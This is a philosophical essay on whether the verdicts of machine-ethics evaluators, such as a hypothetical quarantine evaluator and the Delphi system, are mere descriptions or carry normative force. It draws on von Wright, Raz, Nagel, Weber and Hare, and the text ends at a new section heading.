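# Do Descriptive Moral Verdicts from Machines Carry Normative Force?

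## What the verdict says and what normative force would be

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, build systems that take moral considerations into account. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found papers describing 48 such systems. Some systems in the field, called evaluators here, take a description of an action and return a moral verdict based on a standard, called the criterion. The makers of some evaluators insist that a verdict only describes whether an action meets the criterion, and that what anyone does about it is a separate matter. Whether they are right depends on what the verdict means and on what it would be for a verdict to have normative force, roughly the power to bear on what someone ought to do.

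Suppose an infection breaks out in a town of 1,000 people. The council can expect 60 deaths if it does nothing and 30 if it seals off one quarter of the town. A staff member enters the quarantine plan into an evaluator whose criterion is survival, and it returns "moral: promotes survival".

The computation behind that line only compares 30 with 60. Both figures are totals for the whole town, so they don't show who the 30 are or whether people inside the sealed quarter die so that people outside it can live. Real systems have worked in much the same way. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a program by Lindner and colleagues that can apply act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome. In life-or-death dilemmas, the program's numbers stand for deaths.

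### Describing and prescribing

A descriptive claim is about what is the case, while a normative claim is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. "Sealing the quarter would cut expected deaths by 30" is descriptive, and "the council ought to seal the quarter" is normative. Another normative claim, from Laitinen's *Varieties of Normativity*, is that we ought to abstain from causing unnecessary suffering.

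A sentence's grammar does not reliably show whether it is descriptive or normative. "Most people in the town think the council ought to seal the quarter" contains an "ought" but is descriptive, because a pollster could check it without having any opinion about quarantines. Philosophers have argued since David Hume about whether descriptive claims can ever yield a normative one.

People use "moral" both descriptively and normatively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Morality* separates the two senses. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society or group endorses, or that an individual accepts for herself. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions. Quite possibly no society has ever endorsed that second code. The entry compares the two senses to two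 notions of food, one covering what people do regard as food and the other what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. A survey can settle what people do regard as food, but not what they would regard as food under those conditions.

The descriptive and normative senses of "morality" commit a speaker to different things. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone outside a group can accept a complete account of the group's morality in the descriptive sense without concluding anything about how she should behave. But someone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense must regard some conduct as immoral, possibly including things she wants to do.

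Researchers on machines and morality often don't make clear which sense they mean. Vida and colleagues, whose findings the current entry reports, surveyed nearly 100 papers and found no consistency in whether they treated morality purely empirically or also normatively. This confusion predates research on machines. Wong, in *Morality, Definition of*, observes that philosophers arguing about morality's normative force tend to assume a definition of it, and that the differences among their definitions undermine the arguments.

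### Four readings of the criterion

Written out, the criterion behind the outbreak verdict is "X is moral if it promotes survival". That sentence has at least four readings.

The maker may be stipulating a definition, announcing that in this system "moral" is short for "promotes survival". Scientists often do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Audun Dahl tells his colleagues that they have no pressing need to find the correct definition of "moral", as long as they are clear about which one they are using. A stipulation can be useful or useless but not false, and the maker could replace "moral" with "category S" without losing any information. Yet makers never do. Dahl himself wants a technical definition to overlap to some extent with messy everyday use, and that overlap is presumably why makers keep the word "moral".

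Or the sentence may report the code of this town or some other group, whose members count an action as moral if it promotes survival. On this reading it can be false, since some societies rank loyalty to the group or obedience to tradition above preventing harm. Suppose the townspeople hold that nobody may ever be kept from a dying relative. Then their code condemns the sealing, at 30 deaths or at 60, and the evaluator has misdescribed the code even though its arithmetic is right. This reading also has to specify whose code is meant, which isn't easy in a large society where people belong to several groups with conflicting rules.

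A third possibility is that the sentence is about means to a goal. If the aim is to keep people alive, sealing the quarter is a good way to do it. Similarly, a good move in chess is one that makes the player more likely to win, as Baker explains in *The Varieties of Normativity*. On this reading, the verdict is a conditional moral claim that holds only if the goal is assumed. If the verdict is wrong, the most likely reason is bad epidemiology.

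The final claim is the substantive moral one, that promoting survival really does make an action right. A maker who claims this is proposing a theory of right action, as Bentham and Mill did, and disagrees with anyone who thinks that fairness to the people inside the quarter could outweigh the number of people who survive.

The readings differ in what a resident of the quarter would be disputing if she protested, "Sealing us in isn't moral." If the verdict stipulates a meaning for "moral," she is only using the word differently. If it reports the town's code, she is saying that the evaluator has got the code wrong. If it is about means, she needs to show that the sealing won't save lives, or else she is assuming some other goal. She contradicts the verdict on a question of ethics only if it makes a substantive moral claim, and that is almost certainly what she thinks she is doing.

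Makers can shift from one reading to another without noticing, because definitions of morality tend to contain theories of it. Some philosophers have treated a social goal as part of what "morality" means. For Stephen Toulmin it was the harmony of society, for Kurt Baier "the good of everyone alike", and for Bernard Gert the lessening of harm. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that the line between a definition and a moral theory is not sharp. Scientists face the same problem when they define morality by its function, as Joshua Greene does when he calls it a set of adaptations that let selfish individuals reap the benefits of cooperation. The current entry objects that such accounts often give the function the theorist thinks morality ought to serve, when many actual moralities are dysfunctional. A maker who says that morality is simply for survival is open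 to the same objection.

The word "if" is also ambiguous. It may state a sufficient condition, so that promoting survival is one way for an action to be moral and there may be others. Or it may mean "if and only if", as it does loosely in dictionaries and textbooks. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that consequentialists "define an action as morally good if it maximizes well-being or utility", where "define" suggests a full definition but "if", taken strictly, gives only a sufficient condition. The difference matters when the evaluator judges an action with no effect on survival. Suppose the council considers publishing an honest apology for its slow response, which will save nobody. If promoting survival is only a sufficient condition, the criterion doesn't settle whether the apology is moral. If it is the full definition, the apology is not moral, a surprising result that the maker would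 have to defend or explain away.

The word "moral" also doesn't settle the action's status. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, divide a machine's moral reasoning into three stages. In moral evaluation, the machine weighs the relevant features of each option. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible, forbidden, obligatory and so on. In moral decision, it picks one and carries it out. Their example is a content-moderation program facing the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Suppose censoring the post earns 3 "moral points" and leaving it up earns 4. Under a rule that permits any option with a positive score, the program may do either, though leaving the post up is preferable. With the same scores, a stricter rule that permits only the top-scoring option would forbid censoring it.

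The outbreak verdict has that gap. Saving 30 lives implies "the council may" or "the council must" only given some rule, and the screen doesn't show one. Even "best" would not imply "must". Baker mentions the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. If there are acts beyond the call of duty, this is one, since it is the morally best thing to do but not required.

### Four senses of force

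"Normative" is about as ambiguous as "moral". In *Defining Normativity* (2019), the philosopher Stephen Finlay finds that theorists who call a judgment normative may mean different things. Some mean that the judgment is about a special kind of fact, such as what someone ought to do. Others mean that it has a certain psychological function, such as expressing the speaker's attitudes or putting pressure on choice. Someone can say without contradiction that a judgment is normative in one sense but not the other. For verdicts, a finer distinction among four kinds of force is useful.

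A verdict has force in a logical sense if it entails an "ought", so that anyone who accepts the verdict but denies that the council ought to act contradicts herself. If the entailment requires an added premise, called a bridge premise, such as "one ought to do what promotes survival", then the force belongs to the verdict and the premise together.

A weaker kind of force is giving a reason, which counts in favour of an action without deciding the matter. Baker's example is the choice between working on, which would get more done, and taking a nap, which would be pleasant. There is a reason for each, and one has to weigh them. The council might likewise have a reason to seal the quarter and a better reason not to. But thirty fewer deaths seem to count in favour of sealing it whether or not anyone runs the evaluator, so it isn't obvious that the verdict adds a further reason.

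The third kind is endorsement. Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, retells a story by Richard Hare about a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern for it, and the guest cheered up because he was in fact concerned about several things. Parfit disagrees with Hare. He thinks suffering really does matter, and that saying so states a truth and doesn't just express a concern. But if Hare is right about words like these, the natural question about "moral: promotes survival" is whose concern it expresses. It may be the maker's, or that of the councillor who reads the verdict aloud at the meeting.

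Last, a verdict may simply cause people to act, an effect that psychologists can measure. A verdict can influence people who have no reason to heed it and fail to influence people who do.

The readings differ in which of these forces they could have.

| Reading | Entails an "ought" | Gives a reason | Expresses endorsement | Moves people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated definition | No | None beyond the facts it sums up | No | Possibly, through the everyday associations of "moral" |
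| Report of a code | Only an "ought" of that code | To people with some cause to heed the code | Not if the speaker stands outside the group | Those who accept the code, or fear its enforcers |
| Claim about means | Only with the goal and a bridge premise | Perhaps to people who have the goal | Of the means at most | Those who want the goal |
| Substantive moral claim | If "moral" means "required" | On most views, if the claim is true | Normally | Often |

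Philosophers dispute several of these cells. The top row is awkward for makers who say they only describe. A stipulated verdict has the least claim on anyone's conduct, but it may still influence what people do, because readers see the word "moral" and not the maker's definition.

### Chess, etiquette and what one really ought to do

"Ought" has at least two meanings, and people who disagree about descriptive verdicts can easily be using different ones.

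Any standard that a person can meet or fail to meet creates a kind of correctness. Baker calls this formal normativity, though "standard-relative normativity" is more descriptive. His examples include the rules of chess, club rules, the law and the standards of beauty at the Miss America pageant. A person can ignore such a standard, or break it on purpose, without making a mistake she needs to worry about. Authoritative normativity, by contrast, is supposed to settle what people "really and truly" should do (McPherson and Plunkett 2024, *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*).

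They ask us to imagine that Jacob writes down rules for everyone who enters his treehouse, including a rule that they must speak in rhyme. Naftali comes in and speaks prose. By the treehouse rules, he ought to have rhymed, but most people feel that this doesn't settle what he really ought to have done. They raise the same further question with a person who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while prudence requires her to take the money and run. She then asks what she ought to do, given all of this. She already knows what she ought to do by each standard, so she is asking for something else.

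A standard can lack authority even if nobody can opt out of it, as etiquette shows. McPherson points out in *Explaining Practical Normativity* that someone who isn't playing chess makes no mistake by sliding a knight diagonally across the board, whereas someone who opts out of politeness is still rude. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the rules of etiquette settle how he should live just because they apply to him. Similarly, a maker who showed that the survival criterion applies to every action would not have shown that anyone must heed it.

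The outbreak verdict has standard-relative normativity. By the survival criterion, sealing the quarter is correct and doing nothing falls short, and *by that criterion* the council ought to seal it, just as Naftali ought to have rhymed. Everyone can accept this, including the maker who says the system only describes. The open question is whether the verdict has any normativity beyond that.

Some philosophers doubt that any norms have authoritative force. Philippa Foot wrote that the supposed special use of "ought" "makes no sense at all", and Baker notes that people who try to explain it mostly rely on metaphor or emphasis, such as saying that authoritative norms *really* tell you what to do. If the doubters are right, the evaluator's verdict lacks authoritative force, but so does every human moral verdict. McPherson and Plunkett raise, without endorsing, a different worry that there may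 be several equally good notions of authority, which may conflict. If they do, the council could be bound to seal the quarter under one notion and bound not to under another.

### What the systems return

The outbreak evaluator is only one kind of machine-ethics system, and other kinds produce different outputs. Some systems, such as Delphi, predict opinion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) faults Delphi for blurring description and prescription. Others, including the outbreak evaluator, apply a principle to reach a verdict. An early program called Jeremy did this by looking for the action that would bring the most pleasure to the people affected. A third kind gives advice based on the user's own values, so two people with the same question may get different answers. A fourth kind chooses an action and performs it. Zhong and colleagues report, for example, that Vanderelst and Winfield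 programmed a small humanoid robot to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

A current language model can give a moral judgment, a forecast or a decision, depending on how the question is worded. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented models with the same dilemmas but varied the question: whether an action was morally right, what people would actually do, or just "Do you report?" A model's answer to one of these questions need not match its answer to another.

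Four views of the outbreak verdict compete:

- The verdict is a report, and it binds no one.
- Calling the sealing "moral" already prescribes it, whatever the maker intended.
- The verdict binds people who share the goal of survival, and only them.
- Survival is a goal that no one can set aside, so the verdict binds everyone.

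## The view that the verdict is a report and binds no one

People often use moral and legal language without telling anyone what to do. A lawyer who says that the tax is due in April isn't ordering her client to pay it, and a historian who writes that a Spartan boy had to steal his food isn't recommending theft. A maker who calls the outbreak verdict a report claims that it works the same way. The council learns from "moral: promotes survival" how sealing the quarter fares by a criterion, but it still has to decide what to do. Philosophers and social scientists worked out most of the case for this position decades before anyone built an evaluator.

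### Giving a norm and reporting one

In *Norm and Action* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew the basic distinction between creating a norm and reporting that one exists. The chapter is available online as the Gifford Archives' *Norms Language and Truth*. Someone who says, "You may park your car in front of my house," may be giving permission. If so, he creates a norm, and it makes no sense to ask whether his words are true. Or he may be telling a visitor about the parking regulations, and then what he says is true or false. Its truth depends on what von Wright calls a norm-proposition, the proposition that a certain norm exists.

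The same words can give a norm or report one, and for von Wright only their use determines which. This helps the maker answer the easiest objection to him, that "moral" sounds like a recommendation. "You may park here" also sounds like one to a visitor, even when the speaker is only passing on the rules.

Von Wright also explains what makes such a report true. The visitor may park there because a regulation permits it, but explaining why the regulation exists requires mentioning the aims of whoever issued it. The same distinction applies to the outbreak verdict. Sealing the quarter counts as moral because the criterion is survival and 30 deaths are fewer than 60. Only the maker can explain why the criterion is survival, and the verdict doesn't depend on his explanation being a good one.

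Whether an utterance creates a norm also depends on who is speaking. Hilpinen argues in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* that a normative utterance, in the right circumstances, makes its own content true, whereas the truth of a descriptive utterance depends on the norm system it refers to. Suppose the council votes for the quarantine and its chair announces, "Residents of the quarter must stay inside." From then on, under the town's regulations, they must. If the evaluator had printed the same sentence an hour earlier, it would have been false, and printing it would not have made it true. The evaluator has no standing to issue norms to the town unless the council has agreed in advance to treat its output as binding. Åqvist, discussing the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, notes that a norm-proposition need not prescribe anything and may just record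 that a lawmaker has issued a norm.

We can also use norm-propositions in ordinary factual reasoning. In his next chapter, also in the Gifford Archives, von Wright reads the principle that "ought" entails "can" as linking the fact that a norm exists to a fact about what people can do. If the town has a norm requiring the council to seal the quarter, it follows that the council can seal it. This inference draws one fact from another, so it doesn't conflict with Hume's separation of "ought" from "is".

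All this supports the claim that the verdict is a report, but gives less support to the claim that it binds no one. A driver who hears that a regulation forbids parking on her street has received a pure report, but she should still move her car, because the regulation it describes binds her. Similarly, if the council really has an obligation to protect life, the news that sealing the quarter would save 30 people bears directly on what it must do. The maker can say that his verdict creates no obligation, but he would need an argument about ethics to say that the council has none. Von Wright doesn't supply one. His examples are mostly commands, permissions and the rules of games, and he declines to discuss whether moral norms are true or false.

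### Speaking from someone else's point of view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way to say "ought" without meaning it as one's own view. He called such statements detached. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines going to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend, noticing meat in one of the dishes, and telling her that she shouldn't eat it. He eats meat himself and sees no reason not to, but he is working out what she should do from a vegetarian's point of view. He isn't urging vegetarianism on her. He also isn't reporting what vegetarians believe, since no vegetarian may ever have had an opinion about this dish. Lawyers make detached statements whenever they advise on laws they think foolish, and Raz's other examples include a Catholic expert on Jewish law who advises an Orthodox friend.

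The outbreak evaluator's verdict is closer to a detached statement than to a norm-proposition, because no one has issued a norm about sealing this quarter for it to report. The evaluator works out what the criterion implies for a new case, as the dinner guest does. On this account, the full verdict would be "from the point of view of someone who judges actions by survival, sealing the quarter is moral". Neither the maker nor the staff member who typed in the plan has to hold that point of view.

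But the dinner remark works because the two friends know that she is a vegetarian and he isn't. If a stranger told another guest not to eat the stew, the guest would take it as a rebuke or a warning about food poisoning. The evaluator is somewhere between the friend and the stranger. The words "promotes survival" name the criterion, but the council can't tell from the screen whether the maker accepts it.

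The remark is also useful only because the vegetarian will act on it. Raz held that a detached statement does not commit the speaker to the view it expresses. That is enough to keep the maker from being committed to the verdict, but the statement can still guide the person who hears it. It can also lose its detachment when someone repeats it. A councillor who reads the verdict aloud, word for word, to support her motion to seal the quarter is endorsing it.

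### Anaemia and the price of an end

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended something close to the maker's position in *The Structure of Science* (1961). A physiologist who examines an animal's blood and judges that the animal is anaemic is applying a standard, and may have to use discretion in a borderline case, but he is only judging how far the animal fits a description. Nagel called this a characterizing value judgment. If the physiologist adds that anaemia is a bad condition to be in, he makes an appraising value judgment, which expresses approval or disapproval. People can characterize without appraising. A researcher who needs anaemic mice for a drug trial, for example, may welcome the diagnosis. Nagel admitted that the two kinds of judgment are often hard to separate in practice, but he thought it could be done.

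By this standard, the outbreak verdict could be a characterization. It places the quarantine among actions that promote survival, and a councillor who cares more about residents' freedom can agree that it belongs there. But "moral" is one of the main words people use to express approval, whereas "anaemic" is a medical term to which doctors have to add any disapproval themselves. Nagel shows that someone can apply a standard without endorsing it, but not that a listener will hear "moral" as only a classification.

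In his 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, the German sociologist Max Weber considered what science can contribute to policy. He argued that a scientist can tell a person who has a goal which means will achieve it, what side effects to expect, what else she values that she would have to give up, and whether her goals are consistent. She must decide for herself whether the goal is worth what she would give up. Weber's later lecture *Science as a Vocation* includes an example that applies directly to the survival criterion. Medical practice, he said, is based on the assumption that doctors should preserve life. A doctor may keep a dying patient alive while the patient begs to die, but whether life is worth living, and when, is not a medical question.

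Like Weber's doctor, the outbreak evaluator takes survival for granted and works out what serves it. The maker can therefore claim Weber's support, though Weber's requirements don't suit him very well. Weber's scientist would have to tell the council how many people inside the quarter would die who would otherwise have lived, and how many would lose their wages or be unable to visit a dying parent. He would then stop, because Weber wanted scientists to make clear to their audience, and to themselves, where analysis ended and their own valuing began. An output on this model would not need the word "moral" and would read something like "sealing the quarter saves 30 lives on balance and causes the following harms".

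### Delphi as a report of opinion

The best-known machine with a claim to be purely descriptive is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how its creators trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, all compiled from existing datasets that crowdworkers had labelled. Most of the judgments came from Social Chemistry, which took its situations from sources such as the *Dear Abby* advice column and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers had turned these situations into rules of thumb, each containing an action ("running the blender at 5am") and a judgment on it ("it's rude").

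Delphi answers a query with a label and a short phrase. For an action, the label is positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual), and the phrase might be "it's rude" or "you shouldn't". For a moral claim such as "women cannot be scientists", the label is agreement or disagreement, and the phrase might be "no, women can". The model generates the label and phrase together as text, from patterns in its training examples, without looking anything up or applying a principle. For about 193,000 of those examples, the phrase was not a crowdworker's own. The original dataset supplied only a two-way label, such as good or bad, and the researchers derived a phrase from it. So the difference between "it's fine" and "it's good" may not reflect a difference in anyone's opinion.

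If Delphi reports opinion, the right check is whether its answers match what people think. On examples it had not seen, it matched the crowd's judgments 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 without any examples to imitate. Delphi also called performing genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. We can show that this is a bad prediction of opinion without doing any ethics, because almost nobody thinks so. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and they criticise the field for testing mainly whether models match human judgments. That complaint is fair for a system that is supposed to reason about ethics or give moral advice, but matching is the right test for one that only reports opinion.

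Jiang and colleagues write that their aim is "only to develop a descriptive model of human moral commonsense". They contrast a descriptive statement, "people think abandoning babies is bad", with a prescriptive one, "abandoning babies is bad". The example is unlucky because Delphi's answers look like the prescriptive sentence, with "it's bad" but no "people think". The natural defence is von Wright's point about use. A guide who tells tourists "you take your shoes off here" is describing a custom, and the tourists understand that without being told.

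Delphi's first visitors don't seem to have readily understood its verdicts as reports of what people think. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute that built Delphi at first billed it as a "moral machine". It added a disclaimer within days, after offensive answers had spread on social media, and soon required visitors to tick three boxes of terms and conditions before asking a question. The institute thus supplied the "people think" missing from the answers, but only later and on a different part of the website.

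Critics, including Talat and colleagues, objected that a system that gives the most common moral answers can't avoid prescribing. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and published the dominant answers by country or region. Those researchers would probably insist that they don't endorse the answers, and Jiang and colleagues argue that Delphi's output can be read the same way. Moving from "most people think this is wrong" to "everyone should agree that it is wrong" requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues don't offer. They also don't endorse using Delphi for human decisions, and they acknowledge a risk that people will treat such systems as moral authorities.

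The analogy answers one objection completely. If the critics' claim is that any summary of moral opinion is a prescription, the survey is a counterexample. But a reader can recognise the survey as a report because of features that Delphi lacks:

- The survey's tables show who answered and how they split, so a reader can see that 45% of a country disagreed with the other 55%. Delphi returns one phrase, with no population or percentage attached.
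- The survey records answers that people gave. Delphi predicts answers to questions that may never have been put to anyone in the crowd.
- A sociologist opens the survey to learn about Swedes. A person who types "should I yell at my coworker?" wants to know what to do, and the researchers trained Delphi on questions in exactly that form.

This makes Delphi's output easy to mistake for a prescription, but it doesn't make it one. Much of the problem looks fixable with clearer wording. "About 80% of American crowdworkers would call this rude" would be a report under any interpretation, provided the figure was right.

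The 2021 paper is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a new version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, which makes narrower claims. It describes the system as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants". The 2021 paper called the dataset representative of "people's morality and ethics", but the new one says it represents the judgments of particular participants, primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Both papers report the figure of 92.8%, but the new one describes it as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels, rather than the rate at which it predicts "the correct judgment".

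In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues still describe Delphi as predicting descriptive judgments rather than "prescribing a 'moral truth'", but they now concede that complete value neutrality may be impossible. They also present a retrained version, Delphi+, meant to show less of the crowd's prejudice, which is an odd goal if Delphi only reports the crowd's judgments. The World Values Survey analogy does not appear in the main text or the methods. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and they leave theorists and society to debate whether a successor might one day give ethical advice.

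These changes make Delphi's claim to be descriptive more credible, because a report of opinion has to specify whose opinion it is. But the methods section still describes the yes-or-no labels as showing whether "general society" agrees with a statement. Educated, white American crowdworkers don't represent general society, so a prediction that matches their opinions may not match other people's.

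### A premise left to the reader

The maker of the outbreak evaluator can't simply use Delphi's defence, because Delphi's answers are about what people think and the survival criterion doesn't record anyone's opinion. His position is closer to that of *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. The post proposes that AI systems should learn what "human values" are from evolutionary psychology, the study of how evolution shaped behaviour. In an aside for philosophers, the writer, whom one critic calls Roger, explains that unless he says otherwise, his "should" is short for a claim about how humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge.

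He then argues that it would be a mistake to give moral weight to AI systems' interests. With very capable systems, he thinks, the mistake could lead to human extinction. "I strongly recommend not doing this," he writes, adding that this is prudential advice and not a normative claim. A commenter found the advice obnoxious and the disclaimer more so. The commenter argued that a sentient being's suffering matters, whatever evolution has to do with it, and that the author was plainly making a normative claim and should "just own it".

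The author replied that "IF you do X, THEN everyone will die" is a factual statement. To make it normative, he would have to add that everyone dying is wrong, so doing X is wrong. He had left that step "as an exercise for the reader", partly because normative claims about AI tend to start fights in the comments, and partly because he doesn't believe in moral truths that are independent of human psychology. He admitted that he expected about 99.9% of his readers to add the missing premise. The critic answered that the author therefore did have normative intent and was hiding it to avoid criticism.

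The author is right about the conditional. Elsewhere in the thread he imagines an alien who wants humanity dead, learns that X would kill everyone, and happily does X. A human reader can accept the same sentence about X and draw the opposite conclusion, so neither can decide what to do from the sentence alone. An enemy of the town could likewise agree that sealing the quarter promotes survival and take that as a reason to keep it open.

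The rest of what he wrote is less convincing. "I strongly recommend not doing this" is not a conditional, and an alien who accepted every fact in the post would still reject it. He restates the advice as "IF you don't want everyone to die, THEN don't X" and says that this isn't normative either. Von Wright would have disagreed, since he treats "If you want to make the hut habitable then heat it" as a norm about means to an end, which he calls a technical norm, although he admits that he isn't sure how such norms relate to the facts behind them. The author seems to use "normative" to mean "moral". If a claim is normative whenever it is about what someone ought to do or has reason to do, prudential advice qualifies. Elsewhere in the thread, he also describes his message as "first of all, don't kill everyone" and calls that "a very basic moral precept".

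So the critic is right that the author was doing more than reporting. If he leaves out a premise because he is confident that nearly everyone will supply it, he is relying on that premise to convey his conclusion. If a staff member tells the council that 30 more people will die unless it seals the quarter by six o'clock, she hasn't said "ought", but nobody at the meeting will think she is indifferent. The author is only guessing that as many as 99.9% of readers would add the premise, though psychologists have run experiments on how people fill such gaps.

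The charge of "hiding" is unfair, however, because the author said what he was leaving out and why. It also gives no reason to doubt the conditional, since a person with an agenda can still have the facts right. The critic's better objection was factual. He argued that giving AI systems moral weight doesn't have to mean accepting a risk of extinction, because people could archive the systems until they were able to look after them safely. The author said he had no problem with that plan. Both wanted humanity to survive, and much of their disagreement was over whether X leads to everyone's death.

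The maker of the outbreak evaluator can therefore truthfully say that his verdict contains no instruction to the council. He would find it harder to say that he isn't trying to influence anyone if he chose survival as the criterion because he expects every council to care about it. He was hoping to do more than inform the councillors if he would be dismayed to see them read "moral: promotes survival", agree that it was accurate, and leave the quarter open.

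## The view that calling an action moral already prescribes it

Suppose the councillors agree that sealing the quarter is moral and then leave it open. The British philosopher Richard Hare would have suspected that they didn't mean it, or that they were using "moral" in a diluted sense. According to his theory, prescriptivism, people use words like "right" and "wrong" to settle what to do, so anyone who sincerely calls an act wrong commits herself to an imperative against it. If Hare was right, the maker can't put "moral" on the screen in its ordinary sense and claim only to have described something.

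### What "wrong" adds to the facts

Hare distinguished two kinds of meaning in *The Language of Morals* (1952). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of purely factual statements if necessary. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that facts determine when it applies. A moral statement can have both. For example, "The council ought to seal the quarter" entails "Let the council seal the quarter". In a town where everyone judges health measures by the death toll, it also conveys that sealing the quarter saves lives. Hare wrote in *Prescriptivism* (1998) that the descriptive meaning varies between cultures while the prescriptive meaning stays constant.

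Hare's argument for a constant element starts from disagreement. In *Objective Prescriptions*, he imagines one society that calls right whatever increases total wealth, and another that calls right whatever divides it equally. If "right" only described, it would mean something different in each society, and the two peoples couldn't disagree about economic policy. The same situation can arise with evaluators. Suppose the council buys a second one, whose criterion is freedom of movement, and it returns "immoral: confines residents". If both verdicts only classify the plan, they are as compatible as "large" and "green". Yet the council would surely think it had received conflicting advice, which Hare's view can explain.

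He thought that advice can't follow from facts alone. When a tyrannical mistress tells her cleaner "The stairs are dirty", the cleaner knows what to do only because the house has a standing order that someone must clean dirty stairs. In the outbreak verdict, "30 deaths and not 60" is a statement of fact, like the remark about the stairs. The word "moral", in its ordinary use, would add the prescription, as the standing order does in the house.

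*Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's theory, quotes his view that telling someone to do something is answering the question "What shall I do?" Hare never said that moral statements are imperatives, and he didn't think that prescribing meant putting pressure on anyone. The hearer may disobey, and the speaker may even want him to. Hare's example is a sadistic schoolmaster who orders his boys to keep quiet, hoping they will talk so that he can beat them. He has still told them to keep quiet. By this standard, the maker's hopes for the council don't settle whether his verdict prescribes anything.

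The theory fits some of the evaluator's verdicts better than others. "Immoral" plausibly entails "Don't do it", but "moral" may mean only "permissible", which doesn't entail an imperative to seal the quarter. A maker who wanted to prescribe as little as possible could stop the evaluator from returning "immoral".

The usual first objection to Hare is that people often admit they ought to do something and don't do it. A councillor whose sister lives in the quarter might agree that the council ought to seal it and still vote against sealing it. Hare first replied that such people are either psychologically incapable of acting or using "ought" in an off-colour sense, though he later accepted that the explanation varies from case to case. His first reply is hard to believe of the councillor, because she seems to understand "ought" perfectly well.

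The American philosopher John Searle objected to Hare's account of words like "good". Someone who says "If this is good, then we ought to buy it" uses "good" in its usual sense without commending anything. Hare answered that "If you promise to come" isn't a promise either, yet Searle explained the word "promise" by the act of promising. Searle also pointed out that people use "Can you reach the salt?" to make a request, which doesn't show that "can" has an imperative meaning, and "ought" may be similar. Searle thought that "good" means something like "meets the standards of assessment", and that people use it to praise because of that meaning.

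Searle's account helps the maker because it means that "moral: promotes survival" can state only that the plan meets a standard. But Searle and Hare both accept that calling something moral often prescribes it, though they disagree about whether the word or the occasion makes the utterance prescriptive. On either account, a councillor who calls the plan moral at a meeting about whether to seal the quarter is recommending it.

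### Attitudes and motives

Expressivists connect moral words with attitudes instead of imperatives. According to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), they regard simple moral sentences as conventional devices for expressing attitudes for or against something rather than beliefs. Such views usually count as non-cognitivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes as the position that moral statements "have no substantial truth conditions". Hare said being called a non-cognitivist made him "extremely cross", because he thought moral statements could be true and people could know them to be true.

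If expressivists are right, the word "moral" conventionally expresses approval, much as "sorry" expresses regret. But a ticket machine that displays "Sorry, out of order" feels no regret, and the railway company may not either. So expressivism explains why the outbreak verdict looks like an endorsement, but it doesn't show that anyone has endorsed the plan.

*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* defines a related view, internalism, roughly as the claim that anyone who makes a genuine normative judgment is necessarily motivated to act on it. Externalists deny this. The test case is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgments while remaining utterly indifferent to them. Internalists either say the amoralist isn't really making moral judgments or weaken their claim to allow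 for people who are depressed or apathetic.

If internalism is true, moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them. The program that compares 30 with 60 has no motives, so it would never have made a moral judgment. The maker could therefore cite internalism in his own defence, even though it might seem to support the view that moral verdicts prescribe, since a judgment that must motivate is more than a report. If a councillor accepts the verdict as her own view, she does make a moral judgment, but she is then the one prescribing.

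### "Moral" in inverted commas

Hare explained the amoralist as someone who uses moral words in inverted commas. *Logic Fact and representation* quotes a passage in which Hare says that someone can tell you "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and mean only that a visit would conform to a standard people generally accept. In this use, "ought" entails no imperative. Hare thought people come to speak this way when their standards are so settled that they increasingly treat value judgments as plain descriptions.

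Delphi's answers fit this account well, since "it's rude" can easily mean "it's what people call rude". The outbreak evaluator fits it only if the townspeople already judge public measures by survival, so that "moral" can mean "what people here call moral". If the maker chose the criterion himself, he isn't reporting anyone's usage and is again stipulating a definition.

In *Objective Prescriptions*, Hare calls non-prescriptive uses of moral words "parasitical" on other people's prescriptive uses. Someone can report what people call wrong only if some people actually call things wrong. Delphi meets this condition as long as the crowd forms its own opinions. But if people began to take their opinions from Delphi, a later version trained on their judgments would partly repeat the earlier version's verdicts.

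### From a record of opinions to a norm

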